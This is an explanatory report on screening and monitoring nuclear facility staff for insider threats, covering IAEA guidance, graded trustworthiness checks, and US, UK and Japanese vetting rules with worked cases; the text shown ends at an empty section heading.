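# Screening and monitoring nuclear staff for insider threats: IAEA guidance, national practice and use in AI research teams

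## The insider problem and who is responsible for it

Nuclear facilities screen and monitor the people who work in them because some of them could steal nuclear material, sabotage equipment or help an outsider do so. Screening means deciding whether someone is trustworthy enough before giving them a pass. Monitoring means watching them afterwards for signs that this has changed. Both make up for a weakness in fences, guards and alarms, which keep out strangers but not employees with valid passes.

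In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. The culprit was never identified, but investigators discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left the country to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, does not connect either employee with the sabotage. It adds that insiders had a part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

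### Who does the vetting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, does not vet or monitor plant workers. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants to verify that States are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they do not assess the staff's character.

Each State is responsible for nuclear security within its borders. The IAEA publishes guidance, and the State decides how much of it to turn into law. The State also appoints a competent authority, the government body or bodies in charge of regulating nuclear security or of vetting. The operator, the organization licensed to run the facility, carries out the rules day to day as it hires people, issues and revokes passes, and supervises work.

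The IAEA also helps countries through training and advisory missions. For example, it scheduled a week-long course in Seibersdorf, Austria, in August 2026 on evaluating a facility's measures against insider scenarios. Its advisory missions review a country's nuclear security, but only when the country asks. The best known, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, has completed more than 100 missions since 1996, but according to NTI, only a third of the countries with nuclear materials or facilities requested one in the past five years.

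### Insiders and insider adversaries

The standard definitions come from the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, published in 2008 and revised in January 2020. An insider is a person with authorized access to nuclear material, to related facilities or activities, or to sensitive information, who could commit or assist a malicious act. Because the definition requires only that a person could do so, it includes the plant's director and a reactor operator with thirty blameless years. It also includes people who work for other organizations but have authorized access, such as contractors, vendors, emergency crews and the regulator's own inspectors. Access can also be remote, as when someone logs in to the plant's network from home.

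An insider adversary is an insider who knowingly and intentionally commits or assists a malicious act. Screening is meant to find these people, but it applies to a large group, very few of whom will ever become insider adversaries.

Insiders hold up to three advantages over an outside attacker:

- **Access** to the areas, equipment, computer systems and information that their work requires.
- **Authority** to carry out operations and, in many jobs, to give orders to others.
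- **Knowledge** of the facility, which may extend to ways of getting round its alarms, its procedures or its records of nuclear material.

One of the three can be enough. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who can hardly enter the plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order sending material elsewhere.

Together these advantages give an insider time, which an outsider rarely has. An insider can choose the weakest target, wait for a convenient moment such as a maintenance shutdown, and spread the act over months. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which a person takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted theft, in which the person repeatedly takes amounts too small for the measuring systems to detect. The thief might falsify records to cover each removal, or hide the material inside the facility and carry it all out later. Small quantities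 of less closely guarded material can add up to an amount that would have required much stronger protection if stored in one place.

### Motives and types

The IAEA lists five motives, which can combine: money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion. An insider may reach the decision alone, sometimes because of a mental health problem, or an outside group may recruit them for their access. Someone who is coerced, for example through blackmail, may not want to do any harm. This range of motives explains why vetting covers debts, health and personal connections.

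The agency also sorts insiders by how far they are prepared to go.

| Type | Awareness and conduct | Likely response to the risk of being identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting insider | Has no malicious intent and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them, for example by means of a disguised link in an email | Does not apply |
| Passive insider adversary | Knowingly supplies information to another adversary and does nothing more | Stops |
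| Active, non-violent insider adversary | Uses stealth or deceit to steal material, disable or ignore alarms, or open doors | Risks discovery of the act, but stops if identification becomes probable |
| Active, violent insider adversary | Does the same, and is also willing to use force against staff | The IAEA names no such limit |

Security planners use these types to write scenarios for testing a plant's defences. The last column matters most for this. An alarm may show that material is missing but not who took it, and an insider willing to risk discovery of the theft may not be willing to risk being identified. Measures that identify who acted should therefore deter passive and non-violent adversaries more than measures that only detect a loss. They are likely to be less effective against someone ready to use violence, and the IAEA warns that a non-violent adversary can turn violent as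 circumstances change.

The distinction between unwitting and knowing insiders is less clear than it appears in the table. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2020), a plan for the agency's later guidance on trustworthiness, includes among its concerns people who help with a malicious act for payment or under threat without fully understanding its purpose. For example, someone who sells a shift schedule without asking what it is for doesn't fit well in either of the table's first two rows.

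### Preventive and protective measures

Defences against insiders can be preventive or protective. Preventive measures aim to stop anyone from attempting a malicious act. They include checks that exclude doubtful applicants before they gain access, continued attention to those who have it, and limits on any one person's access, authority and knowledge. Protective measures detect and delay an attempt under way, help guards respond to it, and reduce the damage or recover anything stolen. Some measures do both. For example, a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task, removes opportunities for a malicious act and means that a second person is there to notice an attempt.

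Most vetting is preventive, but assessors cannot observe motives. They have to infer them from conduct and circumstances, and will sometimes clear someone who is a threat or flag someone who is not. For this reason the IAEA asks operators to layer their measures, so that an adversary who gets past one still has to defeat others. It also asks for a graded approach, in which the strength of the measures matches the harm that could result.

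### The documents, in order of authority

The highest-level rules come from a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which binds the States that have joined it. An amendment adopted in 2005 took effect in May 2016. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes the amendment as a fundamental change. It extended the convention to cover the use, storage and transport of nuclear material within a country and the sabotage of facilities, and it added twelve Fundamental Principles. Parties must apply these principles as far as is reasonable and practicable, so each government has wide discretion. The IAEA ties trustworthiness checks to Principle C, on the legal and regulatory framework, and Principle L, on confidentiality. It also considers that the checks support a State's duties under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires States to keep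 weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

Everything below the treaty belongs to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series, which began in 2006 and now has more than 40 publications. They range from broad Fundamentals through Recommendations and Implementing Guides to detailed Technical Guidance. None of the series is binding, but Member States' experts help to draft the texts, all Member States have 120 days to comment, and a committee of their representatives approves the result. When the agency writes that a State "should" take a measure, it means there is international consensus that the measure, or an equivalent one, is necessary.

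The most influential text in the series is No. 13, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It dates back to recommendations from 1972 and also carries the older label INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. According to Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, this revision was the first to recommend protection against insider threats. It recommends that each State set a policy on when and how to determine whether a person is trustworthy, taking its privacy laws into account and using a graded approach. The State should also ensure that a process exists for assessing the trustworthiness of people with access to sensitive information, nuclear material or nuclear facilities.

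No. 13 often acquires legal force through other documents that refer to it. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, notes that these include some national regulations, many bilateral agreements and the agreements under which the IAEA supplies nuclear projects. Some of these agreements require the parties to follow every future revision, while others name a particular version. However, many national regulators, especially in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, say they follow the spirit of the text rather than its every word.

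No. 8-G (Rev. 1), the January 2020 insider guide that the definitions above come from, is one tier down. It recommends assessing people's trustworthiness when they are hired and periodically afterwards, but it does not give criteria for the assessment or explain how to manage a programme. The IAEA cited this gap as its reason for writing a separate publication, which it hoped to finish in 2023.

That publication, the IAEA's *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* (2026), is Technical Guidance, the most detailed tier. Details of its content, here and in later sections, come from the draft of 23 January 2023, titled *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security*. The final wording may differ.

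The draft distinguishes a trustworthiness assessment from a trustworthiness determination. The assessment is the process of gathering and checking information about a person's honesty, integrity and reliability, and the determination is the positive or negative decision that follows. After a positive determination, the operator can grant access authorization, which is permission to enter an area or use information. Because a determination is based on what was known when it was made, the IAEA expects continued observation and reassessment to support it. The draft offers examples of good practice rather than prescribing a single method, because national laws on privacy and employment differ too much for one method to suit every country.

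### What States have promised

Some governments have gone further than the general guidance, at least on paper. At the Nuclear Security Summit in April 2016, the United States sponsored a joint statement on insider threats, with Belgium as co-sponsor. The Doel sabotage had taken place in Belgium less than two years before (Christian and McLaughlin, 2024). The IAEA circulated the statement to its members in January 2017 as INFCIRC/908, with the backing of 27 States and INTERPOL. The current text, the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024), lists 35 States, and IAEA records show that Poland joined separately in July 2024. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, are not on the list.

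The subscribers promise to help the IAEA develop an advanced training course and to take national measures against insiders. Possible measures include a national policy, better accounting for nuclear material, and information sharing between security staff, personnel departments and police. For trustworthiness programmes, the list includes background checks, medical and psychological testing, drug and alcohol testing, and the reporting of aberrant behaviour, the IAEA's term for conduct that may call for a closer look. It also includes a way for staff to report their own difficulties without blame, and assistance for people under strain.

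The commitment is much looser than the list. States will take actions that "may include one or more" of these items, so a government could meet it by improving its material accounting without testing or vetting any employees. NTI describes the statement as committing States to establish programmes against insider risks, which overstates what the wording requires. The statement's practical value probably lies more in the cooperation it led to. Subscribers have held international symposiums and formed a working group. *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan, Landers and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's activities for 2025 to 2027.

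### The revision of No. 13

No. 13 is now under revision for the first time since 2011. The IAEA began reviewing the top publications of the series in 2019, and the decision to revise them came in 2024. The guidance committee approved project plans at the end of that year, and experts from Member States began meeting in early 2025. Lackner reports that the plan for No. 13 lists insider threats among the gaps but repeatedly stresses that the changes will be limited.

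NTI considers the treatment of insiders in No. 13 too thin. No. 13 already states that insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge to bypass security, and NTI wants it to add that protecting against them takes different methods from protecting against outsiders. NTI's main proposal is a new paragraph under which States should maintain insider threat mitigation programmes, nationally, at individual facilities or both, in proportion to the risk. These programmes would be systematic, documented and regularly reviewed, and their requirements would draw on INFCIRC/908 and No. 8-G. NTI also wants security culture programmes to reduce bias and exclusion among staff, which it says make people worse at recognising threats and less likely to report them.

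Little of this advice would be new, and the new paragraph would still say "should", but the advice would appear in a higher-ranking document. Regulators and treaty negotiators cite No. 13 far more readily than the guides beneath it, so a programme recommended there has a better chance of becoming a legal requirement. Lackner's reasons for restraint are that all Member States must agree to any change and that national rules take longer to catch up with more ambitious revisions, perhaps until the next revision is already under way.

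## Deciding which staff to check and how thoroughly

In its draft on trustworthiness programmes, the IAEA warns that applying every check to every employee would be hard to afford and to staff. It would also expose the private lives of many people who could do little damage. An operator therefore starts by listing the jobs that require a trustworthiness determination and deciding how thorough each check should be. The competent authority approves the list, and applicants should learn about the assessment when they apply.

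### Listing the jobs

The list comes from a job task analysis, which identifies what each job involves and which places, materials, equipment and information it requires. The operator does this analysis after designing the site's physical protection, because the analysts need to know where the secure areas will be. They separate jobs that need direct access to those areas from jobs that people could do elsewhere. For example, a technician who enters a secure room only to read a gauge would not need access if there were a display outside the room. Management then gives unescorted access to as few people as is workable, and these people get the most rigorous checks.

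Moving work out of secure areas saves money and spares people intrusive questions. It is also more dependable than vetting, because no one has to judge a colleague's character correctly.

The IAEA expects certain jobs to remain on the list at most sites. They include reactor operators, handlers of nuclear material, alarm station staff, maintenance engineers, research scientists, transport workers and computer specialists. It also names the people who assess the site's vulnerabilities, because they know where the defences are weakest even if they never touch nuclear material.

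The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its choice of whom to screen on what people are able to do. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) covers new plants that qualify for a lighter programme, scaled to the risk they pose to the public. Even at these plants, operators should screen anyone who will enter a protected or vital area unescorted, and anyone who could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, whether on site or remotely. The guide also covers armed guards, the official who decides on access, and the clerks who collect background information or have unrestricted access to the vetting files, since a dishonest clerk could clear an accomplice without going near the reactor.

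### What makes a job sensitive

The IAEA recommends more comprehensive and more frequent assessments for people who go further into a nuclear site. A typical site has nested areas. The outermost is the limited access area, which the operator controls entry to. Inside it is the protected area, which is surrounded by a physical barrier. The protected area contains vital areas, which hold equipment or material that a saboteur could use to cause a serious release of radiation, and inner areas, which hold the material most useful for a bomb. Some sites add a hardened room for that material.

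Nuclear material has its own ranking, based on type, quantity and enrichment. Category I, the most sensitive, includes two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium, and unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more that contains at least five kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Between 500 grams and two kilograms of plutonium is Category II, and smaller amounts down to 15 grams are Category III. Fresh fuel for most power reactors is only Category III because its enrichment is low. A saboteur could still cause great harm at such a reactor, so a scheme based on theft alone would underrate the risk from many of its staff.

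A further scale ranks radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry, from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. The draft also grades sensitive information as restricted, confidential or secret, but states use their own labels. The United Kingdom uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, so its authorities could not simply copy the IAEA's classes.

### The graded scheme

The draft combines these scales into four levels of assessment. Each level keeps all the checks of the level above it in the table and adds more.

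| What the person can reach | Checks added | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material below Category III, natural or depleted uranium, thorium; radioactive sources in Categories 4 and 5 | Identity, employment, education | 3 |
| Category III nuclear material; radioactive sources in Categories 1 to 3; restricted information | Personal history, finances, criminal record | 6 |
| Category II nuclear material; vital areas; confidential information | Character, drug and alcohol tests, medical evaluation | 9 |
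| Category I nuclear material; vital areas; secret information | Psychological assessment, polygraph (lie detector) test | 11 |

The IAEA offers these levels as an example, not a requirement. It built them from its existing categories of material and information, so they reflect how much harm a person could do rather than evidence about how many insider adversaries each extra check would catch.

The draft lists vital areas under both nine and eleven checks but does not explain which areas belong in each group. A State that adopts the scheme has to decide this itself, and its decision determines whether many reactor staff must see a psychologist and take a polygraph test. Some other placements are also debatable. Someone in charge of the most dangerous radioactive sources would not have to take a drug test, and someone who works with natural uranium would not have their criminal record checked.

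WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association, lists a further draft from October 2024 and a table showing how Member States' comments were resolved, so the published scheme may differ from this one. The IAEA has also been revising the guide on which the information classes are based. The draft of its successor, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), had reached the editing stage by September 2025.

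National systems differ in how they decide which staff get which checks. Under the NRC guide, everyone applying for unescorted access for the first time undergoes the same background investigation, which covers finances, character and criminal record. The requirements vary mainly between plants, because a plant that does not qualify for the lighter programme needs a full programme with additional measures against insiders.

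In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the vetting authority for civil nuclear sites. ONR's *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), a guide for its inspectors, describes a baseline standard with several levels of national security vetting above it. ONR sets the minimum clearance for each kind of site, material, information and vital area in a document it does not make public, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the levels are sensible. British operators can design much of their own security, but they cannot change what a clearance consists of, which stops them from trimming checks to save money.

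### How widely to check

There is a good case for checking almost everyone. A person with little access can still pass on a shift pattern or a colleague's weaknesses, and may later move to a job with more access. Staff may also find a universal check easier to accept than one that singles out a few.

More thorough checks are more expensive, though, and they cause other problems. Slow checks delay hiring, and new employees may need escorts until the checks are finished. The files are also a security risk, because a blackmailer could use a record of someone's debts, illnesses and convictions. The IAEA treats assessment data as sensitive information for this reason. An operator that collects psychological reports on its canteen staff has more sensitive records to protect and must trust more clerks with them.

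A light check for everyone and a deep one for a few people seems the best compromise. The British baseline roughly follows this approach and includes a check for unspent convictions, which the IAEA's lowest level leaves out. Operators can also save money by reusing checks. The NRC lets a plant rely on another plant's approved programme if the person has agreed to have their information shared, which is useful for contractors who move between plants. British employers can accept a baseline check transferred from another organisation, but they must still follow their own recruitment procedures.

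### Escorts, contractors and visitors

Operators can escort some people in secure areas instead of vetting them. The IAEA recommends escorts for people whose trustworthiness has not been determined, such as temporary repair staff, construction workers and visitors. The escort must be authorized to enter the area unescorted.

The draft calls escorting expensive but suggests it for temporary workers when vetting would cost too much or take too long. Both can be right, because escorting costs more the longer a worker stays. A two-day repair takes about 16 hours of an escort's time and a six-month contract takes about 1,000, so escorting suits short visits and vetting suits long ones.

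Escorting also has limits besides cost. An escort who does not understand the work may not notice a technician installing a harmful setting. No one can physically escort a contractor who logs in from another country, although a qualified colleague could follow the session on a screen. An escort can make up for missing information about a person, but the NRC says that someone whom a plant has refused access or dismissed for cause should not enter its secure areas, even with an escort, or operate its systems, even under supervision, until a new assessment finds them trustworthy.

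The IAEA draft adapts the checks to several groups:

- **Temporary workers and contractors** who stay under escort may need only checks of identity, employment and criminal record. Those who need access of their own go through the same graded scheme as permanent staff. The operator should end their access as soon as they leave or the contract ends.
- **Suppliers' employees** who hold sensitive information should face the same level of assessment as the operator's staff, even if they never visit. A dishonest supplier could also send counterfeit parts, so the IAEA wants operators to consider whether the company itself is likely to cheat.
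- **Students and interns** may need only checks of identity, nationality and place of study, with an escort wherever staff need a determination.
- **Visitors** may need only checks of identity and nationality. States can define a short visit as one too brief for an assessment to be practical, and assess long-term visitors under the graded scheme.

Foreign nationals can belong to any of these groups, and a lack of records often makes them difficult to check. Someone who arrived last year has little local history for investigators to examine. The host State can ask the person's home country for information, obtain a foreign police certificate or recognise a determination made there. If the information is unavailable, the operator can restrict or refuse access, though the competent authority may grant access by special decision where the law permits. A determination should not outlast the person's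 work permit.

Applicants from some places could put themselves or their employer at risk by asking the police for a certificate. ONR lets operators consider accepting a formal sworn statement from them instead. This is humane, but it means relying on the applicant's word, and the missing records may be the ones that matter most. British employers must also bar non-British citizens from information marked for UK eyes only, whatever their checks show.

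### Four people at one power station

The cases below apply the draft's scheme to an imagined power station. The IAEA does not work through such cases, so where each one falls in the scheme is a matter of interpretation.

A control room operator is the simplest case. The control room is normally a vital area, so the operator needs at least nine checks. The IAEA also expects reactor operators to have psychological evaluations where national law allows, which suggests that the operator belongs at the level with eleven checks.

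The draft's table has entries for material, vital areas and information but none for control over computer systems, so the assessor has to base a network administrator's checks on what their account can change. Location is a poor guide, because the administrator might work in an ordinary office in the limited access area, or at home, and would then get few checks. If the account controls only the office email and exposes restricted information, six checks are enough. If it can issue passes, switch off alarms or alter equipment in a vital area, the administrator has much the same power as someone inside that area and should have nine or eleven checks.

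How thoroughly to check a contractor's cleaner depends mostly on which areas the cleaner enters. Someone who cleans the visitor centre needs only the light checks for temporary workers, while someone who cleans a vital area alone at night needs at least nine checks. An operator that doesn't want to give medical evaluations and drug tests to a large and changing cleaning crew can vet two or three regular cleaners for the vital areas, or have those areas cleaned during the day, when qualified staff can escort the cleaners.

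A visiting student on a one-day tour needs an identity and nationality check and an escort. If a student spends a year at the plant on a research project that requires confidential design data, they need the same nine checks as an employee who uses that data. An escort would not help much, because the student could remember or copy the information.

### When a job title stands in for access

Job titles, though convenient for a personnel department that already has a list of them, are a poor basis for grading staff because people with the same title can have very different powers. If two network administrators differ in this way, a single grade will be too low for one or needlessly intrusive for the other. A list of titles would also easily miss a headquarters manager who can misdirect material with a false delivery order.

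Employment status can mislead in the same way. In Britain, how long a clearance lasts can depend on whether its holder is on the payroll of an approved sponsor. ONR counts everyone else as a contractor, including former staff whose jobs have moved to an outside company. An engineer whose job is outsourced could therefore have a clearance that lasts for a different period, even though their access and duties are the same. There may be a reason for the difference, since an operator usually knows less about a contractor's life than about an employee's.

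Someone's combined access can also require more checks than any single entry on a list would. Suppose a technician looks after three stores, each with 400 grams of plutonium. Each store is Category III, which requires six checks, but together they hold 1.2 kilograms, which is Category II and requires nine. The technician should have nine checks, because a thief could take a little from each store over time.

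The case against grading staff by job title rests more on reasoning of this kind than on documented failures, but the remedy takes little effort. The operator can compare its list of jobs with the doors each pass opens, the systems each account can change and the orders each person can sign. It should repeat the comparison when people change jobs, because they often keep old permissions when they gain new ones.

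## Screening a person before access is granted

The IAEA's draft on trustworthiness programmes divides the screening of an applicant into seven steps: establishing what access the person needs, requesting an assessment, collecting information, validating it, making the determination, communicating it and handling any appeal. The draft mostly describes a State body assessing the person and making the determination, but the steps are the same where the operator does both.

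In a hypothetical case, a power station wants to hire a 34-year-old maintenance engineer who would sometimes work alone in a vital area. The engineer stole money from an employer at 19 and was convicted. The engineer also worked abroad for four years and returned 18 months ago.

### The request and the applicant's consent

The operator determines which areas and information the engineer needs and whether the job involves being in those areas alone, and the future supervisor confirms the need. The operator then sends the competent authority a formal request with a written justification. Before any checks begin, the authority can reject a request for more access than the job requires. If it approves the request, it decides what information to collect. For access to a vital area, the IAEA's example scheme includes at least nine checks.

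The employer should start collecting information only after the engineer has signed a consent form, on paper or digitally. The IAEA does not accept spoken consent. It wants applicants to receive a statement that describes the assessment's purpose and methods and explains that taking part is voluntary, that they will probably lose the job offer if they refuse, and that they can withdraw later at a similar risk. An existing employee who refuses could lose their job.

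Applicants have only a limited choice about consenting to vetting. European data protection authorities doubt that people can freely consent to an employer's demands, so a vetting scheme in Europe normally needs a basis in law as well. The consent form is more useful to applicants as notice of what investigators will examine and as a limit on what they may do.

The main American rule on access to power reactors, 10 CFR 73.56, sets detailed terms for consent. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the version current in July 2026. An operator may not begin any part of the background investigation without informed, signed consent, and it must tell applicants that they can review the information collected and correct mistakes. If an applicant withdraws partway through, investigators finish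 the checks already under way but start no new ones. They also record the applicant's reason, and other plants can see that the applicant withdrew. This makes it harder to abandon an application after an awkward question and try again elsewhere, but the record also follows people who withdrew for innocent reasons.

### Gathering and checking the facts

Much of the information comes from the applicant, who fills in a questionnaire and may attend an interview to fill any gaps. Investigators add the documents, records and examination results that the job's checks require. They may also check public material such as news articles and social media posts. The IAEA lists "artificial intelligence platforms" among the public sources, without advice on using them. A chatbot can confuse two people with the same name, so an assessor would have to confirm anything it produced.

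Validation means confirming the applicant's account with someone who has no stake in it. If the applicant supplies a degree certificate, the assessor asks the university to confirm it. The IAEA also wants assessors to verify the identity of anyone who provides information about an applicant, since a friend could pose as a former manager. More thorough assessments may require separate organizations, such as government agencies, universities and banks, to confirm the most important facts.

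Official records can be wrong too. Suppose the engineer's form gives the age at conviction as 19 and the police record gives it as 21. The engineer may be lying, or a clerk may have entered the wrong year. The court file should show which age is right. The IAEA recommends resolving every discrepancy before the determination. It also recommends verifying the information behind a refusal before telling the applicant, because an honest person could lose a job over an error.

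### Why the assessor should not decide alone

The draft treats assessing and deciding as separate roles, although one authority may perform both. Someone who has spent weeks investigating an applicant may become attached to a theory about them, and a colleague reading the file for the first time is more likely to notice a gap. The IAEA also warns that applicants could bribe the people who vet them. Separating the roles makes such corruption harder, because a bribed assessor would still have to get a misleading file past the decision-maker.

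This protection is weaker when the file contains false information. A decision-maker who never contacts the referees cannot tell that an assessor invented their answers unless someone rechecks a sample of cases.

Conflicts of interest can arise in either role. The IAEA says nobody should make a determination about a person they know privately or someone who appraises their performance. The second situation could easily occur when a plant's security official has to vet a new director. The agency also wants oversight that prevents one person from being solely responsible for determinations.

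Under the American rule, one person, the operator's reviewing official, decides whether to grant access. An applicant who is refused can ask for an impartial internal review, but no second official has to review an approval. A mistaken approval may therefore go unnoticed until an audit or until the person does something worrying. Reviewing refusals is necessary for fairness, but reviewing approvals would do more for plant security.

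### Weighing an old conviction

The decision-maker now has to judge how much the engineer's theft still matters after fifteen years. The IAEA suggests considering how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and how old the person was at the time. It asks decision-makers to balance favourable and unfavourable facts but does not say how much weight to give each.

The United States has a fuller standard for its government security clearances. Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in June 2017, calls it the whole-person concept. Adjudicators, the officials who decide on clearances, look at a sufficient period of someone's life and weigh the favourable and unfavourable information together. They consider nine factors:

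- the nature, extent and seriousness of the conduct
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether others could use the conduct to put pressure on them
- how likely it is to happen again

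The directive covers people who need a federal clearance, including many at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. It does not govern ordinary access to a commercial reactor, which falls under 10 CFR 73.56. That rule requires the reviewing official to evaluate the applicant's entire criminal record, however old, but contains no list of mitigating factors comparable to the directive's.

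Several of the nine factors favour the engineer, who committed one offence when young and has worked steadily since. But the victim was an employer, and the new job involves working alone. The absence of later offences is also less reassuring because the engineer spent four of the fifteen years abroad, where the assessor may have few records to consult. If the foreign employer and police confirm a clean history, approval seems reasonable. If they do not reply, the directive's instruction to resolve doubt in favour of national security would count against someone who may have done nothing wrong there.

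The decision could depend on whether the engineer discloses the conviction. An assessor can weigh a disclosed conviction, but hiding it would mean the engineer had been dishonest at 34 as well as at 19. Under the American reactor rule, falsifying personal history is enough by itself for a refusal. The directive also treats deliberate omissions as a concern, but a person can lessen it by promptly correcting the omission before anyone confronts them.

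Under such a flexible standard, two adjudicators might reach different decisions from the same file. Fixed rules, such as refusing anyone with a theft conviction, would be more consistent, but they would also exclude people whose offences are no longer very relevant to the assessment, and give those people a strong reason to lie. A written method, training and comparison of similar cases can reduce the inconsistency without removing judgement.

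### The decision and the pass

The authority sends its decision to the operator through a secure channel and keeps a record of the reasons. The IAEA recommends that when the operator issues a pass, the engineer is told which areas it covers, when it expires, which changes in their life they must report and why the operator might revoke it. A refused applicant may be able to appeal, depending on national law.

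The authority is responsible for the decision it made on the facts at the time, but the operator has to manage whatever happens later. The operator should also report any worrying conduct it notices during the assessment. If that conduct calls for discipline, the IAEA does not want managers to wait for the determination or use it in place of discipline.

### The American rule in detail

At a US commercial reactor, contractors may do much of the checking, but only the operator can grant unescorted access. The operator must have "high assurance" that the person is trustworthy and reliable and does not pose an unreasonable risk to the public or to national security. The regulator, the NRC, tightened control of access after the attacks of September 2001 (NRC, *access authorization*). According to the Federal Register (2009), the NRC's orders led to more thorough background investigations, and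 it used lessons from that period in the 2009 rule, which is the basis for today's requirements.

The background investigation in 10 CFR 73.56 has seven elements: consent, the applicant's own disclosures, identity, employment, credit history, character and criminal record. Before receiving a pass, the applicant must also have a psychological assessment and complete training in noticing worrying behaviour. The rest of the rule covers maintaining access, protecting personal files, reviewing refusals and auditing the programme.

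For a first-time applicant, the employment check goes back three years, or to the person's eighteenth birthday if that is more recent. Investigators question every employer from the most recent year. For the two years before that, they need to question only the employer the person worked for longest in each calendar month. The check would therefore cover only the last 18 months of the engineer's four years abroad.

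People who have held access before face lighter checks if the gap is short.

| Time since the person last held access | Main requirements before or just after access resumes |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | Consent, personal disclosures and identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Employment check within five business days after access resumes |
| More than 365 days but less than three years | Employment check covering the gap, and a new psychological assessment |
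| Three years or more | The full process for a first-time applicant |

These shorter checks apply only to people who left on good terms, and they mostly benefit contractors who travel between plants for maintenance shutdowns.

The rule sets no deadline for the whole assessment, but the information collected must be no more than 30 days old when the official makes the determination. One slow reply can make the other results out of date, so investigators have good reason to run the checks in parallel. Access has no single expiry date once granted, but the operator must update the criminal record check at least every five years, or every three for jobs such as reactor operator, armed guard and network administrator. A manager must also reapprove the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, to confirm that everyone on it still needs to go there.

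The federal government uses the applicant's fingerprints to supply a criminal record, which the operator must consider before granting access. The rules reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, exempt some people from fingerprinting, including NRC staff on official business and people responding to an emergency at the site. At some plants that handle nuclear material, the NRC itself decides whether to grant access for the most sensitive jobs. FindLaw's copy of those rules covers jobs in which a person could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage alone, or with help from someone who lacks the same special authorization.

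### The proposed American changes

These requirements may soon loosen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June 2026, includes changes to 10 CFR 73.56. The comment period closed on 27 July. At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. The existing access rule was therefore still in force then, and it remains so until a final replacement takes effect.

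The proposal keeps the initial background investigation, including the first credit check. The most relevant change for new applicants would move the detailed steps for verifying identity from the rule to guidance. The NRC argues that operators would still tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center who has access. This is only partly reassuring, because a search under a false name may find nothing. Fingerprints would help expose an impostor, but mainly one whose prints are already on file.

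Operators would also only have to audit their own access programmes every 36 months instead of every 24, and those of outside contractors every 24 months instead of every 12. An assessor who skipped reference checks could go undetected for longer. At new reactors, the full programme could start when workers load the first fuel into the reactor instead of before fuel arrives on site. The NRC considers unused fuel no more dangerous in storage on site than in transit.

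In its statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argues that the wider package would make plants more vulnerable to save their owners money. The NRC estimates total savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and says security would remain adequate. The estimate also covers guards, drug testing and much else, so it does not isolate the savings from changes to vetting. Within vetting, the longer audit intervals look harder to justify than the more flexible identity checks, because audits are one of the few ways to catch a bad approval.

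### Who decides in Britain and Japan

In Britain the operator carries out the baseline employment checks, but the State decides on national security clearance through the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The clearance process can draw on police and Security Service records that an employer could not search.

The main clearances, from least to most thorough, are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. Applicants should normally have lived in the United Kingdom for at least three, five and ten years respectively, although a shorter period does not automatically rule them out. The engineer, who has been back for only 18 months, would not meet any of these requirements. Security Check clearance can last up to ten years before a formal review, and Developed Vetting clearance normally lasts seven. In the early 2020s the government's central vetting service aimed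 to complete most Security Checks in 25 working days and most Developed Vetting cases in 95, but it often missed these targets.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority changed its rules to require trustworthiness checks only in 2016, after years of debate about privacy. As in the United States, the operator decides whether to grant access, but it relies heavily on workers' own declarations, supporting documents, interviews and tests. It has no equivalent of the fingerprint search that American plants run through the FBI.

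An operator knows the job and can often decide faster than a government office, but it loses money while a post is empty, which gives it a reason to approve a doubtful applicant. A State authority has less commercial pressure and better access to secret records, but its delays cost the operator money. The IAEA accepts either arrangement, provided that a State that leaves the decision to operators gives them the necessary information that only the State holds. Operators make the decision in both the United States and Japan, but the American system comes closer to meeting this condition, so the two systems offer quite different protection.

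### How weak checks can pass as complete

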